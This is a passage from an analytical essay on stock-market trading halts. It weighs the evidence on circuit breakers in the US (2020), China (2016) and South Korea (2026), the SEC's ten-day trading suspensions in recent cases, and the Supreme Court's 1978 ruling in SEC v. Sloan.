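| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | 9.8% | 5.2% |

The group compared these days with January 2020, when markets were calm, and with the other turbulent days between 24 February and 1 May. It concluded that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm. The evidence that they did no harm is fairly good. On the three days with morning halts, the opening and reopening auctions together handled about as many shares as the opening auctions had in January, so buyers and sellers had not left the market. After trading resumed, more stocks hit the upper edge of their price bands than the lower edge, except on 18 March, when the numbers were about equal.

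The evidence that the halts "calmed" the market is weaker, and the SEC was right to call it inconclusive. Price quotes settled after each reopening, but three of these halts came within six minutes of the open, and prices usually swing most in the first minutes of the day and then settle even without a halt. The report is also inconsistent about how calm the market became. Its conclusions put volatility after the halts near the January level, but its detailed analysis puts it near the level of the other turbulent days, with only exchange-traded funds returning close to January's.

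On the magnet effect, the group pointed out that the index kept falling after each halt and stopped short of 13 percent, so neither threshold seemed to determine where prices ended up. This doesn't test the theory, which is about what traders do before a halt. Traders also had almost no time to act before three of these halts. S&P 500 futures had already fallen to their overnight limit of 5 percent, and on 16 March the halt came one second after the open.

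The S&P 500 index is misleading even for the four minutes before the halt of 9 March. Connault (2020), an analyst at the exchange IEX, reconstructed that morning's trading. A large fund that tracks the index was already down 7 percent by about 9:10, but the index opened down only 3.6 percent. It uses each stock's last closing price until that stock trades, and NYSE, which opens some stocks partly by hand, had not yet opened them all. With current prices for every stock, the index would have crossed the 7 percent threshold at 9:30:01. Its steady slide to that threshold was mostly a delayed response to prices that traders already knew, but a researcher who looked only at the index might think the threshold was pulling it down.

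18 March is the only day on which the market approached the threshold slowly enough to study. It began to fall at about 10:45 and took two hours to get there. Between 12:50 and 12:55, the number of shares on offer at the best prices was close to January's level for most groups of stocks, so dealers were evidently not pulling out ahead of the halt. This is evidence against a strong magnet effect, but it comes from only one afternoon.

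The World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' global trade body, reached a similar conclusion in its announcement *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*. Its researchers found that selling pressure eased and prices became more informative after the four halts, and that traders held back from aggressive trading just before them rather than rushing to sell. To check the results, they compared the smallest members of the S&P 500 with stocks just outside the index and found no significant difference. But the halts stopped trading in both groups, so the comparison shows only that index membership made no difference. The federation also reported a less favourable result, that dealers were more reluctant to offer liquidity after a market-wide halt than after a halt in a single stock.

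*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* (Li and Yao, 2023) studied the same halts without the backing of an exchange body. It used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in another. Volatility and the spread (the gap between the best buying and selling prices) rose immediately after trading resumed. But trading volume also rose, with more buying of the stocks that had fallen hardest, and Li and Yao concluded that the halts helped on balance. The federation's researchers, by contrast, found that trading costs fell. Both results may be right if costs rose for a few minutes and then dropped.

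Hui Chen, who co-wrote *The Dark Side*, told Vereckey that he saw "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" as the index neared the threshold, and that the market would probably have been fine without the halts. On this evidence, the halts did little visible damage, but nobody has shown that they helped much.

It isn't clear who used the 15 minutes, because computers can run an auction in far less time. Connault saw moments in the 9 March halt when many orders disappeared at once while nothing else was happening in the market, which suggests that people were overruling their own algorithms. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange has since started reopening index futures after ten minutes, so that stock traders have five minutes of futures prices to go by before shares reopen.

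### China's four-day circuit breaker

China's stock market fell steeply in 2015, and the authorities responded with a circuit breaker based on the CSI 300, an index of 300 major stocks listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen. A 5 percent fall from the previous close would halt trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent fall would close the market for the day.

The rule took effect on 4 January 2016. The index fell 5 percent that day, which halted trading for 15 minutes. Seven minutes after trading resumed, the loss reached 7 percent and the market closed. On 7 January the index crossed both thresholds again, so early that the whole session lasted half an hour, including the halt. The authorities suspended the breaker that day, after four trading days in operation.

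Setting the two thresholds so close together was probably the worst choice. After the first halt, with the index down 5 percent, an investor knew that a fall of another 2 points would stop her from selling until the next trading day. If she might need to sell, she had to do it in the first minutes after the reopening. The first two American thresholds are 6 points apart, and the second triggers only another 15-minute halt.

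The first threshold was also low for such a volatile market. Chen advises setting thresholds in proportion to normal volatility, which would make China's wider than America's. And because the second threshold ended trading for the day, traders who waited to sell risked having to hold their shares overnight. Chen and colleagues find that the magnet effect is strongest near the threshold and early in a session, and the Chinese market met both conditions on 7 January.

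China's thresholds were nearly the same as those American exchanges had dropped 18 years earlier. The American thresholds, about 4.5 and 7 percent, were triggered in October 1997. According to the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group, many people believed afterwards that the low thresholds, the small gap between them and the early market close may have added to the selling when trading resumed.

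Those seven minutes are the best evidence for a magnet effect, but they are not proof, because a market that has just lost 5 percent can easily lose another 2 on the same bad news. Whether or not there was a magnet effect, the first halt plainly did not calm traders, and the breaker failed because it closed the market on half the days it was in force. An American advisory subcommittee took the Chinese case seriously enough in 2016 to suggest moving the first US threshold back to 10 percent. The exchanges' group rejected the idea in 2021, and the only person who sat on both bodies had changed their mind after seeing the data from March 2020.

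### Halts that begin and end at different times

Unlike a market-wide halt, a pause in a single stock leaves other securities trading. This causes trouble for exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which hold a basket of shares but trade like one share. Dealers normally keep an ETF's price close to the value of its basket by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other.

On the morning of 24 August 2015, American share prices fell sharply at the open, and the price bands introduced after the flash crash triggered pauses in many stocks and funds. Trading in them resumed at different times. When some of the shares held by an exchange-traded fund (ETF) were paused, dealers could not tell what the fund was worth or sell those shares as a hedge, so they bid low or stopped bidding. Some ETFs traded far below the value of the shares they held. Each pause followed the rule for its own stock, but nobody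 had designed the rule for hundreds of simultaneous pauses.

The exchanges have since improved how funds reopen. Some now use a collar like NYSE Arca's, which limits the auction price to a range that widens. After the halts of March 2020, ETFs that reopened under such collars were less likely to be paused again within half an hour than ETFs that reopened without them. Nasdaq, which had not used collars for these auctions, has now adopted them.

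Moise (2023) found that pauses in individual S&P 500 stocks still interfered with trading that month and fragmented the market when it was under stress. The paper also linked these pauses to jumps in the price of the biggest fund that tracks the index.

### South Korea's repeated halts in 2026

The Korea Exchange halts its main market for 20 minutes when the KOSPI, South Korea's benchmark index, has been at least 8 percent below the previous close for one minute. During the halt it accepts only order cancellations, and then it holds a ten-minute auction. The exchange also has thresholds at 15 and 20 percent.

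The breaker had tripped six times before 2026, and it tripped six more times by 7 July 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Finance minister says gov't seeks complementary measures against single-stock leveraged ETFs* (2026). The halt of 6 November was the year's eleventh according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korean market hit by 'Black Friday' as Kospi plunges below 5,000* (2026), but the tenth according to a Yonhap news agency report carried by The Korea Times, *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026). Eleven is more likely, because Yonhap appears to have missed an earlier halt. It called the halt of 28 July the seventh, but Financial News (2026) had already counted seven by 13 July.

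The table shows what the index did after seven of these halts. The later readings come from Korea JoongAng Daily's *Policy failure is behind roller coaster market* for 4 March and 28 July; Financial News (2026) for 9 March and 26 June; DSIJ's *KOSPI Trading Halted for 20 Minutes* for 23 June; UA.News' *South Korea halts trading after KOSPI falls more than 8%* (2026) for 15 October; and IBTimes Australia's *KOSPI Plunges 6% After Triggering Circuit Breaker* for 6 November.

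| Date (2026) | What the KOSPI did after the halt |
|---|---|
| 4 March | Ended with the steepest daily fall of the year to late July |
| 9 March | Recovered to 6.5% down by 2:30 p.m. |
| 23 June | Fell further, to nearly 10% down |
| 26 June | Little changed, at 8.4% down |
| 28 July | Fell further and closed 10.8% down |
| 15 October | Closed 7.6% down |
| 6 November | Touched 8.7% down, then closed 6.0% down |

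The index fell further after three halts, recovered some ground after three and barely moved after one. The readings come from different times of day, so they are only a rough guide, but they look much like what we would expect if halts had no effect on the direction of prices. The recoveries may also have had other causes. On 6 November, for example, the government held an emergency meeting while the market was open.

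Korea's circuit breaker trips often, which helps in studying the magnet effect, but the arrival of a new kind of fund partway through the record complicates the evidence. On 27 May 2026, trading began in 16 ETFs that each promise twice the daily return of a single stock, either Samsung Electronics or SK hynix. These two chipmakers made up 52 percent of the market's value in July, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *A familiar Wall Street fund structure rattles Korean markets*.

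Suppose investors put $100 into a fund that offers twice a stock's daily return. The fund borrows or uses derivatives to hold $200 of the stock. If the stock falls 10 percent, the holding is worth $180 and the fund is worth $80. To offer twice the next day's return, the fund should hold only $160 of the stock, so it has to sell $20 into a falling market. The Korea Times editorial *Single-stock leverage* (2026) called this a "dangerous feedback loop" because the selling lowers the price, which forces more selling.

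The funds resemble the leveraged optimists in Chen's model, but they sell by formula rather than out of fear. They would speed up a fall towards 8 percent even if no trader expected a halt. Five of the year's first seven halts came after the funds launched, but the two in March came before, and chip stocks were volatile worldwide. Nobody can tell from these dates how much of the selling came from the funds, from bad news about AI spending or from fear of the next halt.

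After a meeting of South Korea's top financial authorities on 29 July, the government promised to cap the share of a portfolio that small investors can put into leveraged ETFs and to raise the cost of trading them, according to The Straits Times' *South Korea steps up leverage ETF curbs after market rout* (2026). The 8 percent threshold still applied in November.

South Korea also has a "sidecar", a smaller measure like the one NYSE once had. If futures on the KOSPI 200 index fall 5 percent and stay down for a minute, the exchange pauses computerised basket selling for five minutes. The KOSPI's sidecar had operated 42 times in 2026 by late July, compared with the previous annual record of 26, set in 2008. Korea JoongAng Daily argued in an editorial that month that sell orders build up during the five minutes and then reach the market all at once. It gave no measurements, but the idea deserves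 testing, and the 42 cases provide more data than exists for any full halt.

None of these measures stopped the longer decline. The KOSPI closed at a record 9,114.55 on 22 June. By 23 November it had fallen 48 percent, and the sidecar took effect for the second session in a row, according to IBTimes Australia's *Kospi Tumbles Over 3% as AI Sell-Off Triggers Sidecar Halt* (2026).

### Finding a fair comparison

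Measuring the effect of a halt requires knowing what prices would have done without it. The American circuit breaker has tripped on only five days since 1988, and on each of them it stopped every stock, so none kept trading for comparison. Turbulent days without a halt are a poor substitute because the market fell too little on those days to trigger one.

The rule's 3:25 p.m. cut-off could provide a cleaner test of the magnet effect. A 7 percent fall halts trading before that time but not after it, so any magnet effect should fade after 3:25. But the market has hardly ever been near a 7 percent fall at that hour, so there is little data for the test.

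Pauses in single stocks are easier to study than market-wide halts, because other stocks keep trading. Brugler, Linton and colleagues used London data in *The cross-sectional spillovers of single stock circuit breakers* to estimate how a halt in one company's shares affects other stocks. These results may not carry over to a market-wide halt, because traders can no longer judge a paused stock's value from the prices of similar companies.

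Halts also make it harder to measure how far news moves prices. When trading stops just after important economic news, the price reaches its new level in interrupted steps. *Breaking news* (Winkelmann and Yao, 2026) shows that some standard methods of estimating the move then give wrong answers, however much data a researcher collects.

With so little direct evidence, models have to guide much of the design. In the model in *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, triggering a halt on volatility instead of price weakens the magnet effect. Chen also thinks price alone is a poor trigger, and wants regulators to look for direct signs of disorderly trading. Either change might have prevented the needless halt of 1997. But traders would find it harder to predict when the market will stop, and the more a trigger relies on judgement, the more they would have to guess what officials will do, which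 the automatic rule had made unnecessary.

### Who gains from a halt

Traders who sell just before a halt avoid being stuck with their shares, but selling is not always a good trade. On 16 March 2020, those who sold when the S&P 500 was down 7 percent avoided a further fall of 5 percentage points by the close. Those who did the same two days later missed a partial recovery.

Setting off a halt on purpose would be much harder. A trader would have to push down an entire index, which in the United States means 500 companies. In South Korea, falls of about 15 percent in Samsung and SK hynix would be enough even if no other stock moved, but causing them would still take an enormous amount of money. By the time of the halt on 6 November 2026, the two companies had lost about $166 billion in value since the previous close. None of these studies documents a trader who provoked a market-wide halt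 for profit.

The evidence that people exploit limits is better for single stocks. Shares in Shenzhen normally cannot rise more than 10 percent in a day. Chen, Gao and colleagues examined individual trading accounts there and found that large investors tend to buy on the day a stock hits its upper limit and sell the next day. The more they buy, the more the price later falls back. The likely explanation is that the limit stops the price from rising as far as eager buyers would take it, so those who buy on the first day can sell to latecomers on the second. Although this rule limits price rises rather than halting trading, it shows how holding a price still can reward people who buy before it moves again.

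Halts also favour traders with better data. During the halt of 9 March 2020, according to Connault, the public data feeds carried almost no new information, while the exchanges' own feeds still showed orders arriving. Just before one large technology fund reopened, a subscriber to Nasdaq's feed could see bids as high as $205 and offers as low as $187, with about 25,000 shares on each side of $193. This gave the subscriber a good idea of where the auction would end up, which an investor relying on the public feed didn't have. The exchanges that wrote the halt rule also sell the better feeds.

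## The SEC's power to suspend a stock for ten days

The SEC gives no warning before it suspends a stock, and no published threshold triggers a suspension, so traders cannot rush to sell beforehand as they may before a circuit breaker. The agency's commissioners vote on each order, and trading can stop the next morning. The order ends after two weeks at most, but many suspended stocks do not trade normally again for months or years.

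### The wording of the statute

Section 12(k)(1)(A) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 allows the SEC "summarily to suspend trading in any security" for up to ten business days if it believes that "the public interest and the protection of investors so require". The Supreme Court observed in 1978 that the SEC can do this "without any notice, opportunity to be heard, or findings based upon a record". The SEC's *Initial Decision on Equal Access to Justice Act Application* (2025), a ruling by the agency's chief administrative law judge, quotes both the statute and the Court.

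Because the condition for a suspension is the SEC's own opinion, the agency doesn't have to prove fraud, or even accuse the company of anything, before it acts. The SEC says a suspension is ordinarily not a finding of wrongdoing.

Another clause, section 12(j), allows the SEC to suspend a security's registration for up to twelve months or revoke it permanently, but only after a hearing on the record. The statute therefore requires more procedure for the longer measure. Skipping the hearing is tolerable for a ten-day suspension because it is short, and this justification weakens if the suspension's effects last much longer.

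A suspension order stops all trading in the stock, whether on exchanges, over the counter or on alternative trading systems, according to an SEC bulletin on companies that miss their filings.

### One order from start to finish

QMMM Holdings is a digital advertising company based in Hong Kong and incorporated in the Cayman Islands. For a year after it listed on Nasdaq, its shares traded between $1 and $4. In September 2025 they rose to $207 and fell to $71 within a week, according to *What Foreign Issuers Should Know About SEC Trading Suspensions* (2026), a note by the law firm Cooley. The company had announced a cryptocurrency strategy, and strangers on social media were urging people to buy its shares.

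QMMM's stock came to the attention of the SEC's new Cross-Border Task Force, according to Securities Lawyer 101's *Latest SEC Trading Suspensions Should Be a Wake Up Call* (2026). The staff's work on QMMM is not public, but a long dispute over an earlier suspension, of a company called Nano Magic, shows how the process works. Staff in the Division of Enforcement write an "action memorandum" asking for the suspension, and the commissioners vote on it. Three of the four commissioners then in office voted to suspend Nano Magic. The company never saw the memorandum because the SEC refused to release even a redacted copy.

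The SEC issued its *Order of Suspension of Trading* (2025) against QMMM on Friday 26 September. The order is little more than a page long and gives one reason for the suspension, "potential manipulation" through recommendations by "unknown persons via social media", apparently meant to inflate the stock's price and trading volume. It contains no trading figures, identifies no promoter and does not accuse QMMM of taking part. It suspended trading for ten business days, from 4:00 a.m. on Monday 29 September until 11:59 p.m. on Friday 10 October.

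In its public notice, *Trading Suspensions* (2025), the SEC told brokers, shareholders and possible buyers to consider this information carefully, and asked anyone who knew more to contact it. Brokers had to stop trading the stock everywhere in the United States.

The order expired automatically, as the statute requires. But on Saturday 11 October, before trading could resume, Nasdaq imposed its own halt with no end date. In June 2026 Nasdaq decided to delist the company. By then QMMM's shareholders had been unable to sell on the exchange for more than eight months.

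### Grounds and numbers

The vast majority of suspended stocks belong to companies that have stopped filing their reports, according to Securities Lawyer 101's *The SEC Just Suspended My Stock! Now What?*. The SEC usually writes to such a company first. If the company doesn't answer, the SEC suspends the stock and at the same time starts a section 12(j) case to revoke its registration. The company then has ten days to respond, or it loses the registration by default. In December 2015, for instance, the SEC suspended Starcore International Ventures and four other companies for missing filings (SEC's *Order of Suspension of Trading* (2015)). Anyone can verify this ground for suspension by looking up whether the company has filed.

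Suspending a stock over doubtful claims takes more judgement, and such claims tend to follow the news. In November 2014 the SEC suspended trading in four small companies over statements about Ebola, and warned that "scam artists often exploit the latest crisis". In the early months of the COVID-19 pandemic it suspended trading in more than 20 companies. The SEC said that one of them, Decision Diagnostics, claimed to have a blood test that gave results in 15 seconds, and forecast that it would sell up to 525 million kits in the first year.

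The SEC can suspend a stock because investors may be mistaking the company for another, even if the company has made no claims itself. In April 2020 it suspended Prestige Capital Corp. because people might be confusing it with Prestige Ameritech, a large maker of N95 masks, according to Burr & Forman's *SEC Suspends Trading in 7 OTC Stocks in 4 Days*.

The SEC cited suspected manipulation in the QMMM order and in 13 nearly identical orders that followed by early February 2026. All 14 companies were headquartered in Asia and had listed on Nasdaq or the NYSE since 2024. Each had raised only $5 million to $15 million in its initial public offering, and the price of such a small stock is easy to manipulate. Charming Medical, one of the 14, rose from $4 to $29.36 within ten days of listing. Newsroom America reported further suspensions, of Happy City Holdings in June 2026 and TJGC Group in October.

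The SEC keeps a public list of suspended companies but does not seem to publish yearly totals. The partial counts vary widely. The agency suspended 379 companies on a single day in May 2012 and 61 in June 2013, according to Securities Lawyer 101's *SEC Trading Suspensions 61 Companies* (2013). In 2021 it suspended 55 abandoned companies in one order (Securities Lawyer 101's *SEC Suspends Trading in 55 Abandoned Issuers in Sweeping Order* (2021)). A yearly total would therefore mostly measure how many abandoned companies the SEC had suspended, not how often it stopped trading in active ones. The 14 recent orders against exchange-listed companies matter more than one would expect from their number.

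### Why over-the-counter stocks stay unquoted

SEC Rule 15c2-11 requires the review that can delay an over-the-counter stock's return after a suspension. A dealer, or market maker, normally has to complete this review and file Form 211 with FINRA before it starts quoting the stock. Once a stock has a steady record of quotes, a "piggyback" exception lets dealers keep quoting it without a new review.

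A suspension breaks that record and ends the exception. In its notices on over-the-counter stocks, the SEC therefore warns that nobody may enter a quote after the suspension until they have "strictly complied" with the rule, as in a notice reproduced by Securities Lawyer 101. QMMM's notice had no such warning because its shares traded on an exchange.

The effect can last long after a suspension ends, as it did for Nano Magic, a Michigan company that makes cleaning products using nanotechnology and had 12 employees at the end of 2019. In April 2020 seven market makers were quoting its stock under the piggyback exception, according to the SEC (2020). The SEC suspended the stock from 1 to 14 May, and when the suspension ended, none of the seven could simply resume quoting it. The company's managers said it took nearly three years to find a market maker willing to file the form.

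In the meantime, the shares could trade only on the grey market, where no dealer publishes a price, and they carried a "caveat emptor" (buyer beware) label. Nano Magic described its position as an "unending form of trading and regulatory purgatory".

Most suspensions happen because investors lack reliable information, and a two-week stop doesn't produce any, so there is good reason not to let dealers automatically resume quoting on the eleventh day. For example, in December 2020, about eight months after suspending Decision Diagnostics' stock, the SEC charged the company and its chief executive with fraud (SEC (2020)), alleging that they had falsely claimed to have a working test. An automatic return to normal quoting in May would have exposed more investors to those claims.

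However, the stock's return to normal trading depends on a private firm with no duty to help. The dealer that files the form has to investigate a small company with a damaged reputation, and it probably earns little because other dealers can later piggyback on its quotes. Even an honest company with complete accounts can wait indefinitely for a dealer to file. The SEC could keep the review and still give a company another way to meet the condition, such as submitting its information directly to FINRA.

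### Why exchange-listed stocks stay halted

The 14 Asian companies' shares traded on exchanges, so Rule 15c2-11 did not prevent them from trading again. Nasdaq and the NYSE kept the shares from trading with their own halts. Nasdaq said each halt would last until the company "has fully satisfied Nasdaq's request for additional information". None of the 14 had resumed trading by late April 2026, according to Cooley, although all of them said they were cooperating and denied any part in manipulation. One of them, the Hong Kong cosmetics company Pitanium, told Bloomberg Government that it had given Nasdaq everything requested so far (*SEC Foreign Firm Suspension Blitz Spurs Monthslong Trading Halts*, 2026).

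The companies mainly object that they may be victims. If strangers inflated the price, a company may have no information that would satisfy Nasdaq and no way to prove it wasn't involved. Cooley advises companies in this position, so it has an interest in making the argument, but Nasdaq conceded much of it. Nasdaq (2026) noted in its filing that the SEC's orders make no specific allegations against the companies or people associated with them, and that the companies had met its listing requirements throughout.

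Nasdaq instead argued that if outsiders can manipulate a stock, it may have too few genuine buyers and sellers to belong on an exchange. In February 2026 Nasdaq asked for a rule that would let it delist such companies even if its staff could not tell who was behind the trading. The SEC approved an amended version in early June, according to *SEC Approves New Nasdaq Delisting Rule* (2026), and Nasdaq used it against QMMM that month.

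The new rule applies only to companies whose stock the SEC has suspended under section 12(k) and whose trading suggests manipulation. Nasdaq can start delisting proceedings as soon as the suspension expires (Securities Law Blog, *NASDAQ Enacts New Rule To Delist Companies Following An SEC Trading Suspension*, 2026). It decides case by case and may consider whether the company's auditors, underwriters or lawyers worked for other companies with suspicious trading. But under this rule, an SEC order that was issued without a hearing and expired within two weeks is now the legal precondition for permanently removing a company from the exchange.

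Nasdaq's argument about liquidity is reasonable for a company whose shares can rise fiftyfold on rumours. But it is an argument about which companies should be allowed to list, and investors who bought the shares on Nasdaq had good reason to think the exchange had already decided that this one should be.

Most of the harm falls on investors who already hold the stock. People who bought QMMM at $207 had lost most of their money before the SEC suspended trading. The suspension then kept them from selling, along with shareholders who had bought at $3 and ignored the promotion. Shareholders have sued two of the companies, Charming Medical and Smart Digital Group, along with their directors, auditors and underwriters. The plaintiffs say that Charming Medical failed to warn them how easily its stock could be manipulated, and that Smart Digital should have disclosed the risk of a suspension. If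 these claims succeed, companies that may have been victims of manipulation will also have to pay damages.

### Asking the SEC to lift a suspension

The statute gives a suspended company no way to object, but Rule 550 of the SEC's Rules of Practice lets anyone harmed by a suspension file a sworn petition asking the agency to end it. The commissioners may hold a hearing, ask for written arguments or decide on the facts they already have. The SEC therefore reviews its own suspension orders, and the rule sets no deadline for a decision.

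Few companies try. At least five have petitioned since 2014, a tiny number compared with the hundreds of suspensions:

| Company | What happened |
|---|---|
| Bravo Enterprises | Petitioned in December 2014 over an Ebola-related suspension; the SEC ruled in August 2015 |
| Xumanii International | Took its case to a federal appeals court, which ruled in 2016 |
| Decision Diagnostics | Petitioned on 7 May 2020; the SEC refused on 29 January 2024 |
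| Nano Magic | Petitioned on 6 May 2020; the SEC agreed on 10 October 2024 |
| A penny-stock company | The SEC refused to end a COVID-era suspension on 25 June 2026 |

The dates for Decision Diagnostics' refusal and for the last case come from Davis Polk's *SEC CFTC Enforcement Update Jan 2024* (2024) and Corso's *SEC's Peirce Says Trade Suspension Appeals Belong In Court* (2026). The quickest of the dated rulings took almost nine months, so all of them came after the ten-day order had expired, too late to be much use as a remedy.

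Nano Magic's petition is an example of those delays. In the weeks before the suspension, its average closing price had risen 218 percent and its trading volume 770 percent, while online posts claimed it had a patent on a disinfectant that killed the coronavirus. The company said it had neither made nor approved the claim. The Division of Enforcement answered that false information can mislead investors whoever spreads it. The statute probably supports the division, since it protects investors regardless of who is to blame.

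Nano Magic filed its petition on the fourth business day of the suspension and asked for a ruling before the suspension ended, but the SEC did not give one. In August 2021, fifteen months later, the commissioners wrote that the petition raised "significant merits and procedural issues" and asked whether the expired suspension was still doing any harm. In February 2022, the company asked a federal appeals court to force a decision. The SEC's lawyers told the court that they expected one "in the coming months". The court declined to intervene, and the SEC ruled more than two years later.

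The company also found that the SEC had confused two brothers. When it voted for the suspension, the SEC believed that Ronald Berman, a Nano Magic director, had sold shares at a profit during the promotion. The seller was his brother Robert, who was not a director. The SEC disclosed the error in April 2022. Nano Magic accused the staff of misleading the commissioners deliberately or through gross negligence. The staff denied this and said that the false claims online were enough to justify the suspension. A short hearing in May 2020 might have caught the error, because the company only needed to say which brother had sold.

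In October 2024 the SEC retroactively cancelled the suspension without giving reasons. Nano Magic (2024) called the decision "unprecedented". The cancellation changed little in practice, because dealers had resumed quoting the stock in 2023. If the SEC had ruled earlier, the company would presumably have regained its piggyback status immediately.

After it won, Nano Magic asked the SEC to pay its legal costs. The administrative law judge, Dean Metry, wrote in July 2025 that the case "raises serious questions about the process", but he refused the request because the law on recovering costs covers only formal hearings, and a Rule 550 petition does not count as one. The same informality had allowed the SEC to take four years. In September 2025 the commissioners agreed to review Metry's ruling (SEC's *Order Granting Petition for Review and Scheduling Briefs* (2025)).

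The SEC maintains that Rule 550 gives companies all the process the Constitution requires. In a separate opinion on the June 2026 refusal, Commissioner Hester Peirce wrote that a suspended company can appeal to a federal appeals court without petitioning the SEC first. This would at least put the complaint before judges who hadn't voted for the suspension. The court would rarely rule within ten business days, but it probably wouldn't take four years.

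### How much evidence of misuse there is

None of these cases proves abuse in any of the four senses used here. The Nano Magic case comes closest to use outside the stated grounds, but a factual error by the staff is abuse only if somebody made it knowingly. The case is also hard to interpret because the SEC didn't explain its decision. The commissioners may have decided that the evidence in 2020 was too weak, or only that the delay had become indefensible. The legal ground for a suspension is also so broad that only a very unusual order would fall outside it.

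Each SEC order expired on time, and the exchanges imposed the longer halts themselves. (The Supreme Court ruled in 1978 on successive SEC orders against the same stock, which are a separate matter.) Tejal Shah, who left a senior post at the SEC for Cooley in September 2025, told Bloomberg Government that the timing of the exchanges' halts suggests coordination behind the scenes. If the SEC had asked Nasdaq to keep a stock halted after the tenth day, it would have got around the statutory limit. But Nasdaq could also have read the expiry date in the SEC's notice and acted alone. The SEC and Nasdaq declined to comment.

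Favouritism is harder to rule out, because all 14 companies are based in Asia and Cooley links the campaign to the Trump administration's "America First" policy. Under the previous administration, the SEC had also suspended a string of stocks promoted on social media, though those traded over the counter, so it did not invent this ground for suspension to target foreign companies. The fair test would be to check whether the SEC also suspended American companies on the same exchanges with equally suspicious price jumps. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

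We can't tell from the petitions how often the SEC gets a suspension wrong, either. One of the five known attempts clearly succeeded, but the companies that petition aren't typical of those suspended. An abandoned company has nobody to object, and a small business with a good case may not be able to afford four years of legal fees. The benefits are just as hard to count, because there is no record of investors who would have bought QMMM on Monday 29 September but couldn't.

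## Renewed suspensions, the Supreme Court's ruling of 1978, and the SEC's wider emergency orders

The SEC let its recent suspensions end on time, but from 1944 until the 1970s it often replaced an expiring ten-day order with a new one based on the same facts, in one case for 13 years. The Supreme Court ended the practice in 1978, in a case that a New York stockbroker with no law degree argued himself. Congress has since given the SEC a separate power to issue emergency orders for the whole market, which the agency can extend only up to a fixed total length.

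### A stock suspended for 370 days

The financier John C. Doyle controlled Canadian Javelin, a company that promised to mine iron ore in Labrador and later copper in Panama. According to a profile in The New Republic, Doyle claimed to have found 2.2 billion tons of copper-bearing material, and rumours spread that the share price would rise as high as $500.

Canadian Javelin's shareholders could sell their shares during only about three of the 29 months between late November 1973 and early May 1976. The SEC first suspended the stock for ten days on 29 November 1973, apparently over press releases that it considered false. It then issued one ten-day order after another until 26 January 1975, as the Supreme Court's *SEC v. Sloan* (1978) recounts. Trading resumed until 29 April 1975, when the SEC suspended the stock again because the Royal Canadian Mounted Police were investigating suspected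 manipulation of its price. This time it issued 37 consecutive orders, which lasted 370 days, until 2 May 1976. (The statutory limit for each order was ten calendar days then and is ten business days now.)

Samuel Sloan owned 13 of those shares but had a much larger bet against the company. According to The New Republic, he was short 33,400 shares when the first series began, and he could not buy any to return during the suspension. On the second day of the hearing, transcribed in the Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Samuel H. Sloan* (1978), he said that the SEC had deducted the undelivered shares from his brokerage's capital, found that he had too little capital, and barred him from the industry for life.

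A federal appeals court upheld the SEC's decision to revoke Sloan's licence. In *Sloan v. Securities and Exchange Commission*, Judge Anderson (1976) pointed out that Sloan was already under two court injunctions, one over his records and capital and one over his price quotations, and that either was enough to justify the revocation. The suspensions were therefore probably not the only thing that ended his career, but they did keep him stuck in a losing bet for more than a year.

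A long suspension can suit a company's managers, even though it keeps shareholders from selling. Sloan told the justices that Canadian Javelin's management had asked the SEC in 1975 to keep the stock suspended, and that different managers had asked again in 1976. By 1978, however, the company had filed a brief supporting Sloan.

### Why the SEC thought it could renew

The statute allowed the SEC to suspend trading in a stock "for a period not exceeding ten days". The SEC took this as a limit on each order, not on the total length of a suspension. On this reading, when one order ended, the commissioners could approve another if they reviewed the facts again and still thought the public interest required it. Harvey Pitt, the SEC's general counsel, defended this reading before the Court in March 1978. Decades later he told The New Republic that he had warned the agency that the argument was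 weak.

The justices wanted to know what a fresh look involved. According to the Supreme Court's transcript of the first day, one asked whether the staff could just report that what they had said last week was still true. Pitt answered that the commissioners would want something new at some point, but not necessarily every ten days. He accepted that 36 orders in a row might be an abuse of discretion, but would not say how many days were too many, because some manipulations take longer to investigate than others. In his view, the only limit on a suspension would have been what a court later thought reasonable.

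Justice William Rehnquist, writing for six of the nine justices, held that the SEC can suspend trading in a stock for at most ten days on "any single set of circumstances". He thought this was the natural meaning of the words, and he found support in the rest of the statute. Where Congress had allowed longer measures against a company or broker, such as the 12-month suspensions of section 12(j), it had required notice and a chance to be heard. Sloan had pointed out that the SEC stopped trading for 370 days without a hearing, longer than the 12 months it could have imposed with one.

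The SEC made four arguments for its reading, and the Court rejected them all. In one, the SEC argued that if it discovered a second fraud a month after suspending a stock, it could surely suspend the stock again, and that the same was true if it discovered the fraud on the ninth day of the first suspension. Since the statute mentions only the public interest and the protection of investors, not new frauds, the SEC concluded that it could renew an order without finding a new fraud. Rehnquist replied that even if the SEC could suspend a stock again because of a second fraud, it didn't follow that it could renew a suspension because of the first.

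The agency also argued that it had no adequate substitute. An injunction takes time and evidence to obtain, and it binds only the wrongdoers, whereas a suspension stops everyone from trading while investors learn the facts. Rehnquist observed that agencies often complain about the delay hearings cause, and said Congress had decided that ten days was long enough to gather evidence. He noted that the SEC had asked a court for an injunction against Canadian Javelin when it began the first series of suspensions. He added that the SEC could inform investors by publishing its reasons after ten days and letting them decide for themselves.

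One of the justices had raised a related objection at the hearing. The SEC could use a suspension to stop the whole public from trading, which Pitt admitted no court would do even after hearing the evidence. The agency therefore had little reason to go to court.

But the SEC was worried about a real gap in its powers, because Section 12(j) applies only to a company that has itself broken the rules. If outsiders manipulate a stock and the SEC needs three weeks to identify them, trading restarts before the SEC can ask a judge to stop them. Rehnquist answered that if the SEC needed to suspend trading for longer, it should ask Congress for that power.

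Courts usually give weight to an agency's long-standing reading of its own statute, but an agency doesn't gain a power by repeatedly exceeding its authority. The SEC had been renewing orders since 1944. Rehnquist gave this practice little weight because he could find no occasion on which the SEC had explained in any detail why the statute permitted renewals.

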